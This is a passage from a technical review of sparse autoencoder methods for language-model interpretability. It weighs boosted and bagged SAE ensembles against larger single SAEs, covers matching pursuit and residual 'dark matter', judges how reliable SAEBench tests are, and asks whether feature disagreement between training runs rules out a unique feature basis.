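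There is a simpler reason to expect the training error to fall. Any stage could output zero, and so leave the residual unchanged, by setting its encoder weights and biases to zero. A stage that trains at least as well as this cannot increase the average squared error on the training data. If every stage removes at least a share $\gamma$ of the remaining error, at most $(1-\gamma)^J$ of the original error remains after $J$ stages.

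In Gadgil and colleagues' experiments, training error fell at each of the eight stages. The first SAE typically explained around 90% of the variance. Each later stage removed on average about 16% of the remaining squared error on GELU-1L, 41% on Pythia-160M and 32% on Gemma 2 2B, calculated from the test errors for one SAE and for eight. The residuals were therefore much harder to reconstruct from a few features than the original activations.

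### Gradient boosting and matching pursuit

The method is named after gradient boosting, a standard way to build a predictor from many simple models. In gradient boosting, each new model fits the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the current prediction. When the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert_2^2$, the negative gradient is the residual, $\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}$.

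Boosting SAEs differs from ordinary gradient boosting in two important ways. First, an ordinary predictor must estimate the residual from other information, such as a house's size when the target is its price, while a boosted SAE receives the residual itself and only has to compress it. Second, gradient boosting commonly multiplies each model's output by a small number to prevent overfitting. In the example, a factor of 0.1 would turn the first stage's correct output of 3 into 0.3 and leave 2.7 for later stages to learn again. This relearning does little harm to predictions, but it would fill an SAE's dictionary with copies of the same features. Gadgil and colleagues avoid this by adding every output at full weight.

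Matching pursuit is more closely related to this method. It finds coefficients for an existing dictionary by repeatedly choosing the feature with the largest inner product with the residual and subtracting that feature's contribution. For example, we can apply it to the activation $(1.3, 1.5)$ with the earlier dictionary $\mathbf{f}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{f}_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{f}_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. It first chooses $\mathbf{f}_3$ with coefficient 1.98, which leaves a residual of $(0.112, -0.084)$. It then chooses $\mathbf{f}_1$ with coefficient 0.112, which leaves $(0, -0.084)$.

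*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts matching pursuit with TopK, which chooses all its features at once. With the encoder from the earlier example and $k = 2$, TopK would choose $\mathbf{f}_3$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$, which have the two largest sums. Their contributions overlap, so the reconstruction would be $(1.19, 3.08)$, far above the target in the second dimension. Matching pursuit gives $(1.3, 1.584)$ because it subtracts $\mathbf{f}_3$'s contribution before choosing the next feature.

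Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built this procedure into an SAE called MP-SAE. Its encoder runs a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps, all using the same learned dictionary. After each step, the residual is at right angles to the feature just chosen, so another step cannot increase the error. However, the residual may not stay at right angles to features chosen earlier. In the example, its inner product with $\mathbf{f}_3$ is zero after the first step but $-0.067$ once the residual is $(0, -0.084)$.

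Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parent features into their children. Matryoshka SAEs avoided this but distorted the relations between children of the same parent. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure when the features overlapped little or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly. On four image models, it also explained more variance than the other SAEs at similar sparsity.

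The features in the dictionaries learned by Costa and colleagues' autoencoder overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, but the features it chose for any one input overlapped less. They present it as a tool suited to hierarchical structure, not as a better SAE in general. They note that it chooses features greedily, so an early choice can rule out the best combination.

Matching pursuit differs from boosting mainly in that all its steps share one dictionary. If it leaves 0.3 of a known feature, it can choose the same feature again and add to its coefficient. A boosted stage cannot use the features of earlier stages, so it has to learn them again. On the circle, matching pursuit reconstructs every activation perfectly in two steps with four features, whereas boosting needs a second set of four.

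*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that adds a feature for a direction in the residual only if it can't reuse an existing one. To be reused, a feature must point in that direction and improve the reconstruction on validation data. A similar check between stages could reduce duplication in boosted SAEs, though the stages would then no longer be separate dictionaries.

### One extra stage for specialist text

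Boosting can also extend an existing SAE to text it handles badly. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE Boost, which freezes a general-purpose SAE and trains one small SAE on its residuals for text on a specialist subject. The added SAE has 1,024 features, with an average of five active at a time during training. It has no decoder bias, so it contributes nothing when none of its features is active.

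The added SAE takes the original activation as input and is trained to predict the residual, whereas a later stage in Gadgil and colleagues' method also takes the residual as input. The first and added SAEs can therefore run at once, as parts of one wider dictionary, but the added encoder has to infer from the activation what the first SAE missed.

The main experiments used layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. Koriagin and colleagues trained the general SAE on educational web text and each added SAE on a billion tokens of chemistry, Russian text or United Nations debates. For comparison, they also added 1,024 features directly to the general SAE and trained only those. The table gives explained variance on the specialist text, with L0 in brackets.

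| Text | General SAE | SAE Boost | Features added directly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemistry | 0.571 (47) | 0.716 (52) | 0.726 (56) |
| Russian | 0.455 (57) | 0.725 (62) | 0.741 (71) |
| UN debates | 0.693 (56) | 0.774 (61) | 0.774 (64) |

SAE Boost changed explained variance on general text by less than 1%. Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates gave better reconstruction of the debates (0.850) but cut explained variance on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

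The large gains over the general SAE come mostly from adding capacity and suitable data, since adding features directly worked equally well or slightly better. The residual target helped SAE Boost use fewer active features and learn features for UN debates that were less similar to the general SAE's than directly added ones were. Koriagin and colleagues suspect that directly added features compete with the old ones. The difference in similarity is the most relevant evidence here that training on residuals reduces duplication, although it comes from only one extra stage, which was trained on different text.

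One of the 1,024 added features responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, while its three nearest features in the general SAE responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Another responded to energy values in chemistry, but its nearest general feature already covered terms for chemical reactions. Both come from five examples that Koriagin and colleagues selected, so they cannot show how many of the 1,024 were new.

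Explanations of the chemistry features were better at predicting when those features were active, scoring 0.75 on average compared with 0.67 for explanations of the general features. But the chemistry features were scored on chemistry text and the general features on general text, which may be harder to describe.

An added SAE can reduce explained variance on general text if it has not trained for long enough. The reduction was as much as 31% with fewer than 100 million training tokens, and became small after about 200 million. A researcher who checked only the specialist text could miss this.

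Koriagin and colleagues also combined the three added SAEs. They had trained each one on the errors of the same general SAE, independently of the other two, so the corrections could overlap. Combining them lowered explained variance only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.711 on chemistry, from 0.725 to 0.714 on Russian and from 0.774 to 0.770 on UN debates.

### What the residual contains

SAE Boost's first SAE was trained on little of the specialist text, so it could be expected to miss features that the next SAE could learn. When every stage trains on the same data, it is less clear what later stages can still learn. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell towards a constant above zero as dictionaries grew, and speculated that activations contain a dense component, such as random noise, that a few features cannot capture.

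Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the residuals of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance an SAE leaves unexplained. They found the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ for which $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{a}$ best predicts the residual of the activation $\mathbf{a}$. They call this prediction the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. The linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE.

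At a fixed sparsity, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contained features the smaller dictionaries had not learned. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. If that trend continues, adding features will not remove it.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part, linear and nonlinear, of the residual from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, which is close to running a second stage of boosting. The new SAEs left 54% of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained. Explanations of the features from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less accurate. A sparse dictionary could therefore capture some structure in both parts, but far less than in ordinary activations.

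The nonlinear part still affects the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the part's size. They also kept the dictionary fixed and tried gradient pursuit, a stronger search for coefficients, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

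Costa and colleagues suggest that some of this dark matter consists of features that a one-layer encoder cannot detect in the original activation but can detect once other features are removed. The circle example shows how this could happen. About 82% of the first stage's residual is nonlinear by the definition above, yet a second stage that reads the residual reconstructs all of it. This result is a reason to let later stages read the residual, as Gadgil and colleagues do, although the second stage in the example finds only features that the first already had.

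Some of the residual may reflect errors in the first SAE rather than structure in the language model. For example, if the first SAE makes a feature's coefficient 0.3 too small whenever the feature is active, the leftover is a regular pattern that a later stage can learn, even though it comes only from the first SAE's error. Engels and colleagues found that the first SAE's output predicted half of the variance in the nonlinear error, but cautioned that this is partly because the error is computed from that output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes errors in fitting a dictionary from structure that a sparse dictionary for one layer represents poorly. It treats a dense component as a proposed explanation that studies of trained models have not yet confirmed.

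Residuals probably also come from the curved shapes that Bhalla and colleagues found spread over many SAE features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a circle to show that an SAE can keep lowering its loss slightly by covering the shape with more and narrower features, possibly instead of learning rarer features elsewhere. Later boosting stages could do the same. Their features would be specific and seldom active together, which is the pattern in the connectivity scores, but they would divide a known concept more finely instead of adding new concepts.

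The size of a residual is a poor guide to how much is left to find. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, most of which lay along a single direction. Outside that direction, they left 33% of the variance unexplained. They reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it accounted for less than 0.3% of their total error. A second stage trained on their residuals would therefore work almost entirely on the unexplained variance outside that direction.

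## Do ensembles beat one larger autoencoder?

An ensemble of eight SAEs has eight times as many features as each member, so it might reconstruct activations better just because it is larger. Gadgil and colleagues therefore compared their ensembles with an expanded SAE, a single SAE with as many features as all eight members combined. They claim in their ICML abstract that ensembles reconstruct activations better than the expanded SAE, are more stable and do better on practical tasks. Their data support the reconstruction claim better than the other two.

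### Set-up and scores

The main experiments used residual-stream activations from three language models, with a different type of SAE for each: ReLU for GELU-1L, TopK with $k = 128$ for Pythia-160M, and JumpReLU for Gemma 2 2B. Each base SAE had about 16,000 features, and Gadgil and colleagues chose its settings so that it explained close to 90% of the variance. They trained on 800 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and tested on 7 million others. They used eight SAEs per ensemble because most scores had begun to level off at that size. They repeated each experiment five times and report 95% confidence intervals.

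The expanded SAE had about 130,000 features. Since the number of active features (L0) also affects reconstruction, it was trained to have about the same L0 as the boosted ensemble. The L0 of naive bagging was not used as the target because it counts many near-copies of the same features.

Their stability score, which they adapted from Paulo and Belrose, is an average of maximum cosines. For run $s$ it equals

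$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{s' \neq s,\; j} \; \mathbf{f}_i^{(s)} \cdot \mathbf{f}_j^{(s')}.$$

Here a "run" is one repeat of the whole experiment, so for an ensemble, $m$ counts the features of all eight SAEs. The score is the average cosine similarity between each feature of run $s$ and the most similar feature across the other four runs.

| | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
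|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Explained variance** | | | | |
| GELU-1L | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| **Stability** | | | | |
| GELU-1L | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.581 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

Boosting reconstructed best on all three models. Its squared error was 30% lower than the expanded SAE's on GELU-1L, 81% lower on Pythia-160M and 90% lower on Gemma 2 2B, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Naive bagging reconstructed worse than the expanded SAE on the first two models and better on Gemma.

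The expanded SAE also scored about as high as boosting on connectivity, the share of feature pairs that are never active on the same input. It scored 0.959, 0.978 and 0.993 on the three models, within 0.015 of boosting each time. A high connectivity score therefore doesn't require training on residuals.

### More active features than dimensions

Gadgil and colleagues argue that the gains from ensembling don't come only from the number of features. That is a fair reading of the reconstruction results, but several details of the comparison make it hard to tell what causes the gains. The objections below are inferences from their published figures.

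On Pythia-160M, an ensemble can use up to 1,024 active features for an activation with only 768 dimensions. If coefficients could be negative, any 768 linearly independent features could reconstruct every activation exactly. Listing the activation's own 768 numbers would also reconstruct it exactly, and would take fewer numbers than 1,024 feature coefficients. An explained variance of 0.998 is therefore unsurprising at this L0 and little evidence that the features are meaningful.

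The expanded SAE had a similar number of active features and reached only 0.987, so boosting made better use of its active features. However, boosting also has a more powerful encoder. The expanded SAE computes all its coefficients from the activation in one step, while a boosted ensemble takes eight steps and can correct earlier errors along the way. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the extra steps from the benefit of training on residuals. MP-SAE, which also works through residuals but uses a single dictionary, would have been an informative comparison.

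The high L0 also puts the expanded SAE at a disadvantage on stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* and the studies it cites all report that features overlap less between runs as $k$ rises. A boosted ensemble trains each SAE with 128 active features, few enough that its codes can be unique in 768 dimensions, while the expanded SAE learns its whole dictionary with 1,024, which is too many. The expanded SAE's low stability may therefore be due to its L0 as much as to its size.

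### A baseline close to chance

The expanded SAE for Pythia-160M has a stability of 0.204, hardly better than chance. The other four runs contain about 516,000 features in total. If these were random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest one to a given feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with it. The expanded SAE for GELU-1L scored 0.372, against a chance level of about 0.21, and the one for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.268, against about 0.10.

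Dead features could explain this. A feature that stops activating early in training stays near its random starting direction, which differs between seeds. If 93% of the features were at the chance level and the other 7% matched as well as those of the base SAE, the average would be about 0.20. Gadgil and colleagues give no count of dead features, so this is a guess. Alternatively, with more active features than dimensions, training may put little pressure on features to move away from where they started. In either case, the result would not show that large dictionaries are inherently unreliable.

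The Gemma result also suggests that the baseline was weak. A bagged ensemble of JumpReLU SAEs, like one of ReLU SAEs, is itself a single larger SAE of the same type, with the thresholds rescaled as well. An SAE of the same type and size as the expanded one can therefore match the bagged ensemble, which explained 97.4% of the variance with a stability of 0.633. The expanded SAE explained 94.8%, with a stability of 0.268. It had fewer active features, which may account for some of the difference in reconstruction, but having 130,000 features does not make such low stability unavoidable.

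### Why naive bagging looks more stable

Naive bagging has the highest stability on every model, but this is because its features are compared with those of more SAEs. The features come from ordinary base SAEs, so they are no more likely to reappear in a new run. A base SAE is compared with four others, whereas a bagged ensemble is compared with four other ensembles, which together contain 32 SAEs.

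Adding SAEs to the pool can raise the maximum cosine similarity but never lower it. For example, a feature that reappears in 10% of runs has a 34% chance of a close match among four SAEs and a 97% chance among 32, so it would usually look unstable in the first comparison and stable in the second.

Boosting also benefits from the larger pool, yet its stability is almost the same as the base SAE's (0.583 versus 0.581 on Gemma). It would probably have scored lower with pools of equal size. Duplicate features could also raise its score, because a later stage that relearns a common feature adds another feature that is easy to match. Boosting is more stable than the expanded SAE by this measure, but there is no sign that its features are more reproducible than those of one ordinary SAE.

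### Explanations of features

A high total L0 might make features harder to interpret, so Gadgil and colleagues also scored machine-written explanations of the features. On GELU-1L, boosting scored 0.863, against 0.714 for the expanded SAE and 0.690 for the base SAE. On the other two models, all four methods scored within 0.02 of one another. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that an ensemble's total L0 is a poor guide to interpretability, and these scores show no loss of interpretability.

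Naive bagging can be used to check how noisy the explanation scores are. Its features are active on the same inputs as the base SAEs' features and differ only in scale, so its average score should be the same. On Pythia-160M, however, naive bagging scored 0.857 and the base SAE scored 0.840, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. The intervals therefore probably understate the noise, at least on this test.

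### Detecting concepts

The first practical test was detecting a concept in a text from a single feature. Gadgil and colleagues averaged each feature's coefficients over the text and chose the feature whose average differed most between training texts with and without the concept. They then trained a simple classifier on that feature and measured its accuracy on other texts. The main version used SAEs for Pythia-70M, trained on 100 million tokens. The table gives the accuracies with 95% intervals.

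| Task | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 0.618 ± 0.030 | 0.600 ± 0.032 | 0.631 ± 0.036 | 0.624 ± 0.037 |
| Programming language | 0.711 ± 0.020 | 0.682 ± 0.025 | 0.715 ± 0.012 | 0.682 ± 0.021 |
| News topic | 0.733 ± 0.021 | 0.746 ± 0.021 | 0.742 ± 0.037 | 0.759 ± 0.021 |
| Language of a document | 0.938 ± 0.016 | 0.942 ± 0.009 | 0.943 ± 0.016 | 0.920 ± 0.015 |

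On all four tasks, the intervals of both ensembles overlap with the expanded SAE's. Boosting did worse than the base SAE on two of the tasks.

The evidence for naive bagging is stronger on the larger models. Across Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, naive bagging beat the expanded SAE in seven of eight comparisons, and the intervals did not overlap in four of those seven. On Gemma, for example, it identified the language of a document with an accuracy of 0.879, compared with 0.738 for the expanded SAE. It also beat the base SAE in all 12 comparisons across the three models, though usually by a small margin.

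Bagging probably does well here because the best feature is chosen from eight runs' candidates. Boosting has as many candidates, but its later stages fit small residuals and so tend to have small coefficients. A rule that picks the largest difference in coefficients will therefore usually pick a feature from the first stage, which is an ordinary SAE.

Bagging loses its advantage when the classifier can use several features, because the best few are likely to be copies of one another. With five features, the base SAE's accuracy on programming languages rose from 0.711 to 0.805, while bagging's rose only from 0.715 to 0.728. Gadgil and colleagues recommend boosting for concepts that need more than one feature. With five features, boosting was more accurate than bagging on all four tasks, but it beat the expanded SAE by at most 0.009.

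### Removing gender cues

The second practical test was to remove a misleading cue from a classifier. Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two professions apart from short biographies in which gender and profession went together, such as male professors and female nurses. They then set the 20 features most closely associated with gender to zero and tested the classifier on biographies balanced by gender. The score is

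$$\frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where the numerator is the gain in accuracy from removing the features, and the denominator is the gain from training on balanced biographies instead. A score of 1 would mean that removing the features worked as well as having balanced training data. These are the scores for Pythia-70M:

| Professions | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
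|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Professor, nurse | 0.039 ± 0.008 | 0.047 ± 0.014 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.004 ± 0.006 | 0.006 ± 0.005 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.013 ± 0.011 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.027 ± 0.006 | 0.037 ± 0.009 | 0.014 ± 0.002 | 0.045 ± 0.014 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.017 ± 0.003 | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.003 ± 0.005 | 0.029 ± 0.003 |

Boosting has the highest average for every pair, but its intervals always overlap the expanded SAE's. The effects are also very small, since even the best score closes less than 7% of the gap.

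The scores were higher on Pythia-160M, where boosting was best on three pairs and reached 0.802 on one. On Gemma 2 2B, boosting again led on three pairs and clearly beat the expanded SAE on two of them. For professor and nurse, it scored 0.594 and the expanded SAE scored 0.154. But for architect and journalist, all four methods scored below zero, meaning that removing the features made the classifier less accurate, and boosting scored lowest, at −0.528.

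Gadgil and colleagues attribute bagging's low scores on Pythia-70M to its duplicate features, some of which remain after the removal. By that reasoning, bagging should also have done badly on Pythia-160M, but it beat the base SAE on all four pairs. Redundancy therefore cannot fully explain these results.

### Other benchmark results

The effect of redundancy is clearer in Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), another SAEBench test. TPP removes the features that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more this harms that classifier than classifiers for other classes. A high score means that a few features carry information specific to that class.

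| Model | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-70M | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.264 | 0.289 | 0.016 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.096 | 0.138 | 0.016 | 0.117 |

Bagging's score on Pythia-160M is about a sixteenth of the base SAE's, a difference far larger than the intervals. The expanded SAE beat boosting on the two larger models, and the intervals do not overlap on Gemma.

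Boosting best preserved the language models' predictions. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, each of the three models kept at least 99.7% of its predictive ability, compared with 97.8% to 98.5% for the expanded SAE. This follows from accurate reconstruction, so it is not separate evidence of better features. On RAVEL, which tests whether features can change one fact about an entity without changing others, the methods differed by at most 0.027 on any model. Feature absorption, measured only on Gemma, was rare for every method, at 0.6% for the base SAE, 0.39% for bagging, 0.23% for the expanded SAE and 0.20% for boosting.

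### How far to trust the benchmarks

Some of the tests may be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench by repeating each test on the same SAE, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with ground-truth features in artificial data. Chanin recommends against using TPP or the removal of misleading cues to evaluate SAEs.

Boosting's best practical results are weaker evidence than they appear because they come from the cue-removal test, which can score a worse SAE above a better one. When the test removed ten features, a perfect SAE built directly from the ground-truth features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When it removed 50 or more, SAEs closer to the ground truth tended to score lower. TPP scores with 50 or more features removed fell as training went on. Bagging's collapse on TPP is easier to believe because its duplicate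 features are a simple explanation.

Concept detection did better in the audit. When it used one feature, SAEs whose features matched the ground truth more closely tended to score higher on artificial data (a rank correlation of 0.70). But on the Gemma SAE that Chanin tested repeatedly, two single measurements had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. Gadgil and colleagues averaged over five runs, which lowers that threshold, but many of their differences are smaller than 0.02.

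Chanin also shuffled the decoder vectors of a Gemma SAE, so that each feature stayed active on the same inputs but pointed in another feature's direction. This barely affected its scores for concept detection and machine-written explanations. Both tests depend on when a feature is active, so neither can confirm that a boosted ensemble has learned the right directions. The audit also cites *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on explanations, concept detection and edits to the model. Gadgil and colleagues don't include such a baseline.

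### What the ensembles cost

The table gives the training times that Gadgil and colleagues report for one run on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Model | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GELU-1L | 3 h | 19 h | 24 h | 32 h |
| Pythia-160M | 6 h | 29 h | 46 h | 48 h |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 h | 60 h | 89 h | 125 h |

Naive bagging takes eight times as long to train as the base SAE, but the eight runs are independent. With eight processors, a bagged ensemble for Gemma would take 11 hours to train. Boosting has to train its SAEs in order, so it can't train them in parallel.

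Boosting takes more than eight times as long because each new SAE needs the residual left by the earlier ones. The published algorithm recomputes that residual from the original activation, so the eighth stage runs seven frozen SAEs on every training example. Saving the residuals would avoid the recomputation, but 800 million tokens of Gemma activations would take about 3.7 terabytes of storage at two bytes per number.

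The ensembles are also slower to use. On average, one batch of Gemma activations took 0.34 seconds with the expanded SAE, 1.40 with bagging and 1.63 with boosting. Gadgil and colleagues consider these times practically the same. That is reasonable for small experiments, but the difference would matter when searching billions of tokens.

### Which method for which use

Naive bagging is worth considering for detecting a concept with one feature, since it beat a single SAE on every task in that test. For this purpose, a researcher could train several SAEs and keep only the best feature, without averaging reconstructions. Bagging is a poor choice for removing or editing features unless the researcher first finds all the copies of each one.

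Boosting suits uses that need an accurate reconstruction, such as replacing a layer's activations without changing the model's predictions. It is also the better of the two ensembles for removing features, although the expanded SAE did slightly better on TPP for the larger models. If the main goal is reproducible features, neither ensemble has a clear advantage over one base SAE. The pooled SAE of Gerasimov and colleagues targets reproducibility more directly, without the extra active features.

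### A fairer test

No other group appears to have published a replication of these comparisons. The existing results don't show whether a boosted ensemble with 64 active features in total would beat a single SAE with 64. A new test could begin by plotting explained variance against L0 for every method, including L0 values well below the number of dimensions.

Training effort should also be equal. On Gemma, boosting used about twice as much processor time as the expanded SAE, and each of its eight SAEs had its own pass through the training data. With the same processor time, the expanded SAE could have trained for about twice as long. This could matter a great deal for stability, because Ghosh and colleagues found that features keep changing long after reconstruction looks good. A count of live features would show whether the larger dictionary was being used.

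Better single SAEs would also be a stronger baseline for ensembles. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) describe a method that fixes the inner product of each feature's encoder row and decoder vector at 1. They report that it improved reconstruction, increased agreement between seeds, and left fewer dead features, with no extra settings to tune.

Each method's stability score should be based on searching the same number of SAEs for matching features. One way to do this is to compare each SAE in an ensemble with one SAE from another run at a time, and report both the share of features with a close match and the average cosine similarity. For boosting, each stage should be scored separately, since an average over eight stages can hide a decline in the later ones.

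The runs also need different starting weights. Brzozowski and Chung found that the archetypal SAEs in Fel and colleagues' stability comparison all started with the same decoder. When they gave archetypal SAEs random starting weights on Pythia-160M, the average distance (one minus the cosine) between nearest features was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The reported stability of archetypal SAEs therefore came largely from their shared starting point, at least in this setting.

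They also point out that a large average activation can make unrelated directions look similar. Cluster centres of Pythia-160M activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with one another, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean. The first SAE in a boosted ensemble receives activations that include this mean, while later stages receive residuals that probably lack most of it. Subtracting the mean before any training would remove this difference between the stages.

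## Does disagreement between runs refute a unique feature basis?

Reproducibility matters because of the hope that a network has a unique feature basis, meaning a single correct set of features. ("Basis" is a loose term here, since a dictionary with more features than dimensions is not a basis in the strict algebraic sense.) The argument against this hope from independent runs has three steps:

1. If a network has one correct set of features and SAE training identifies it, independent runs will agree on every feature, up to order.
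2. Independent runs do not agree on every feature.
3. Therefore either the network has no such set, or SAE training does not identify it.

The conclusion follows, but it doesn't settle whether a unique feature basis exists. Runs would disagree if there were no such basis, or if there were one that training kept missing.

"Correct" also needs a definition. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into simpler ones). Comparing seeds tests only for uniqueness.

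### True features without agreement

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 ground-truth features shared a plane. SAEs found the same directions for these features only about a quarter of the time, even though the features existed by construction. Disagreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that a network has no correct set of features.

The first premise also needs a qualification about dictionary size. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data with only 80 true features, eight of them active at a time. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine was 0.95 between the 80 true features and their learned matches, but only 0.77 between runs, where the average covers all 160 learned features. If the learned features that match true ones have an average cosine of about 0.9 between runs, the surplus features average only about 0.64.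 Runs can therefore recover nearly every true feature and still differ in their surplus features.

A dictionary that is too small also makes runs disagree. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, the two averages were 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows the right dictionary size for a language model, so we should expect some disagreement even if a correct set of features exists.

None of this is evidence that language models have a correct set of features. If activations fill a circle evenly, many sets of directions describe them equally well, and runs would disagree for that reason instead.

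### Weak features and the case for consistency

The second premise is true if runs have to agree on every feature, but in the masking experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, runs disagreed mostly on features that have little effect. Agreement on the other features may be enough to summarize the layer, but not to list all its features.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers can avoid much of the disagreement and should measure it routinely. If features do not reappear across runs, researchers have to repeat the interpretation work for every new SAE. Methods that steer a model or remove a bias by editing features also assume those features are well defined. When a developer trains an SAE on private data, outsiders have more reason to trust a feature that several runs have found.

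To show that high consistency is possible, they trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and 500 million tokens. TopK SAEs reached an average matched cosine of about 0.80. This is a best case, because for each type they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement across three runs. Agreement was higher for features that were active more often:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine between runs |
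|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Matched features with similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of each matched pair's explanations from 1 to 10. The average was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.71 for the least similar pairs.

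These results support consistency as a practical goal, but separate runs are still far from producing a single list of features. Of the 16,383 feature pairs that Song and colleagues sorted by similarity, 2,743 had a cosine below 0.58. At least 16.7% of the features would fail the usual cut-off of 0.7, even in SAEs selected for agreement.

Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many features that were almost never active and agreed poorly between runs, which lowered their average consistency. The conflict may therefore come from differences in how well each group's ReLU SAEs had trained, and it is a reason not to rank SAE types by a single study.

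Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs from separate runs to agree. Two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary if the data are varied enough, both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, and each encoder can recover any code with $k$ active features from its decoded vector. Perfect reconstruction guarantees the last condition only for codes that occur in the data. In the earlier example of a parent and a child feature, two different dictionaries reached zero loss because the data were not varied enough.

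They also propose agreement between runs as a stand-in for agreement with the truth, which nobody can measure in a real network. In their artificial data the two scores were correlated, and agreement between runs served as a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. This does not hold in general, since the ordinary TopK SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on artificial data were more similar to each other than to the ground truth.

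### Agreement on composite features

SAEs can also agree closely on features that are arguably not basic. When Leask and colleagues compared ReLU SAEs of the same size on GPT-2, 94% of features had a counterpart with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7. Yet they argue that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones.

Their illustration is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a separate feature for every coloured shape and describe the same input with only one. An L1 penalty favours the second description for the same reason as in the parent-and-child example, but here colour and shape can be independent. Because the penalty is the same in every run, every run may learn a "blue square" feature.

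To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of an ordinary SAE instead of on the network's activations. It used about four of its 2,304 meta-features to reconstruct each vector. For an original feature that responded to Albert Einstein, the meta-features related to scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

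They tested whether such decompositions made sense by giving a language model the explanations of a feature's active meta-features and asking which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, while guessing would give 20%. The meta-features also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs with small dictionaries. Replacing each meta-feature with the nearest feature from an ordinary SAE, and then retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

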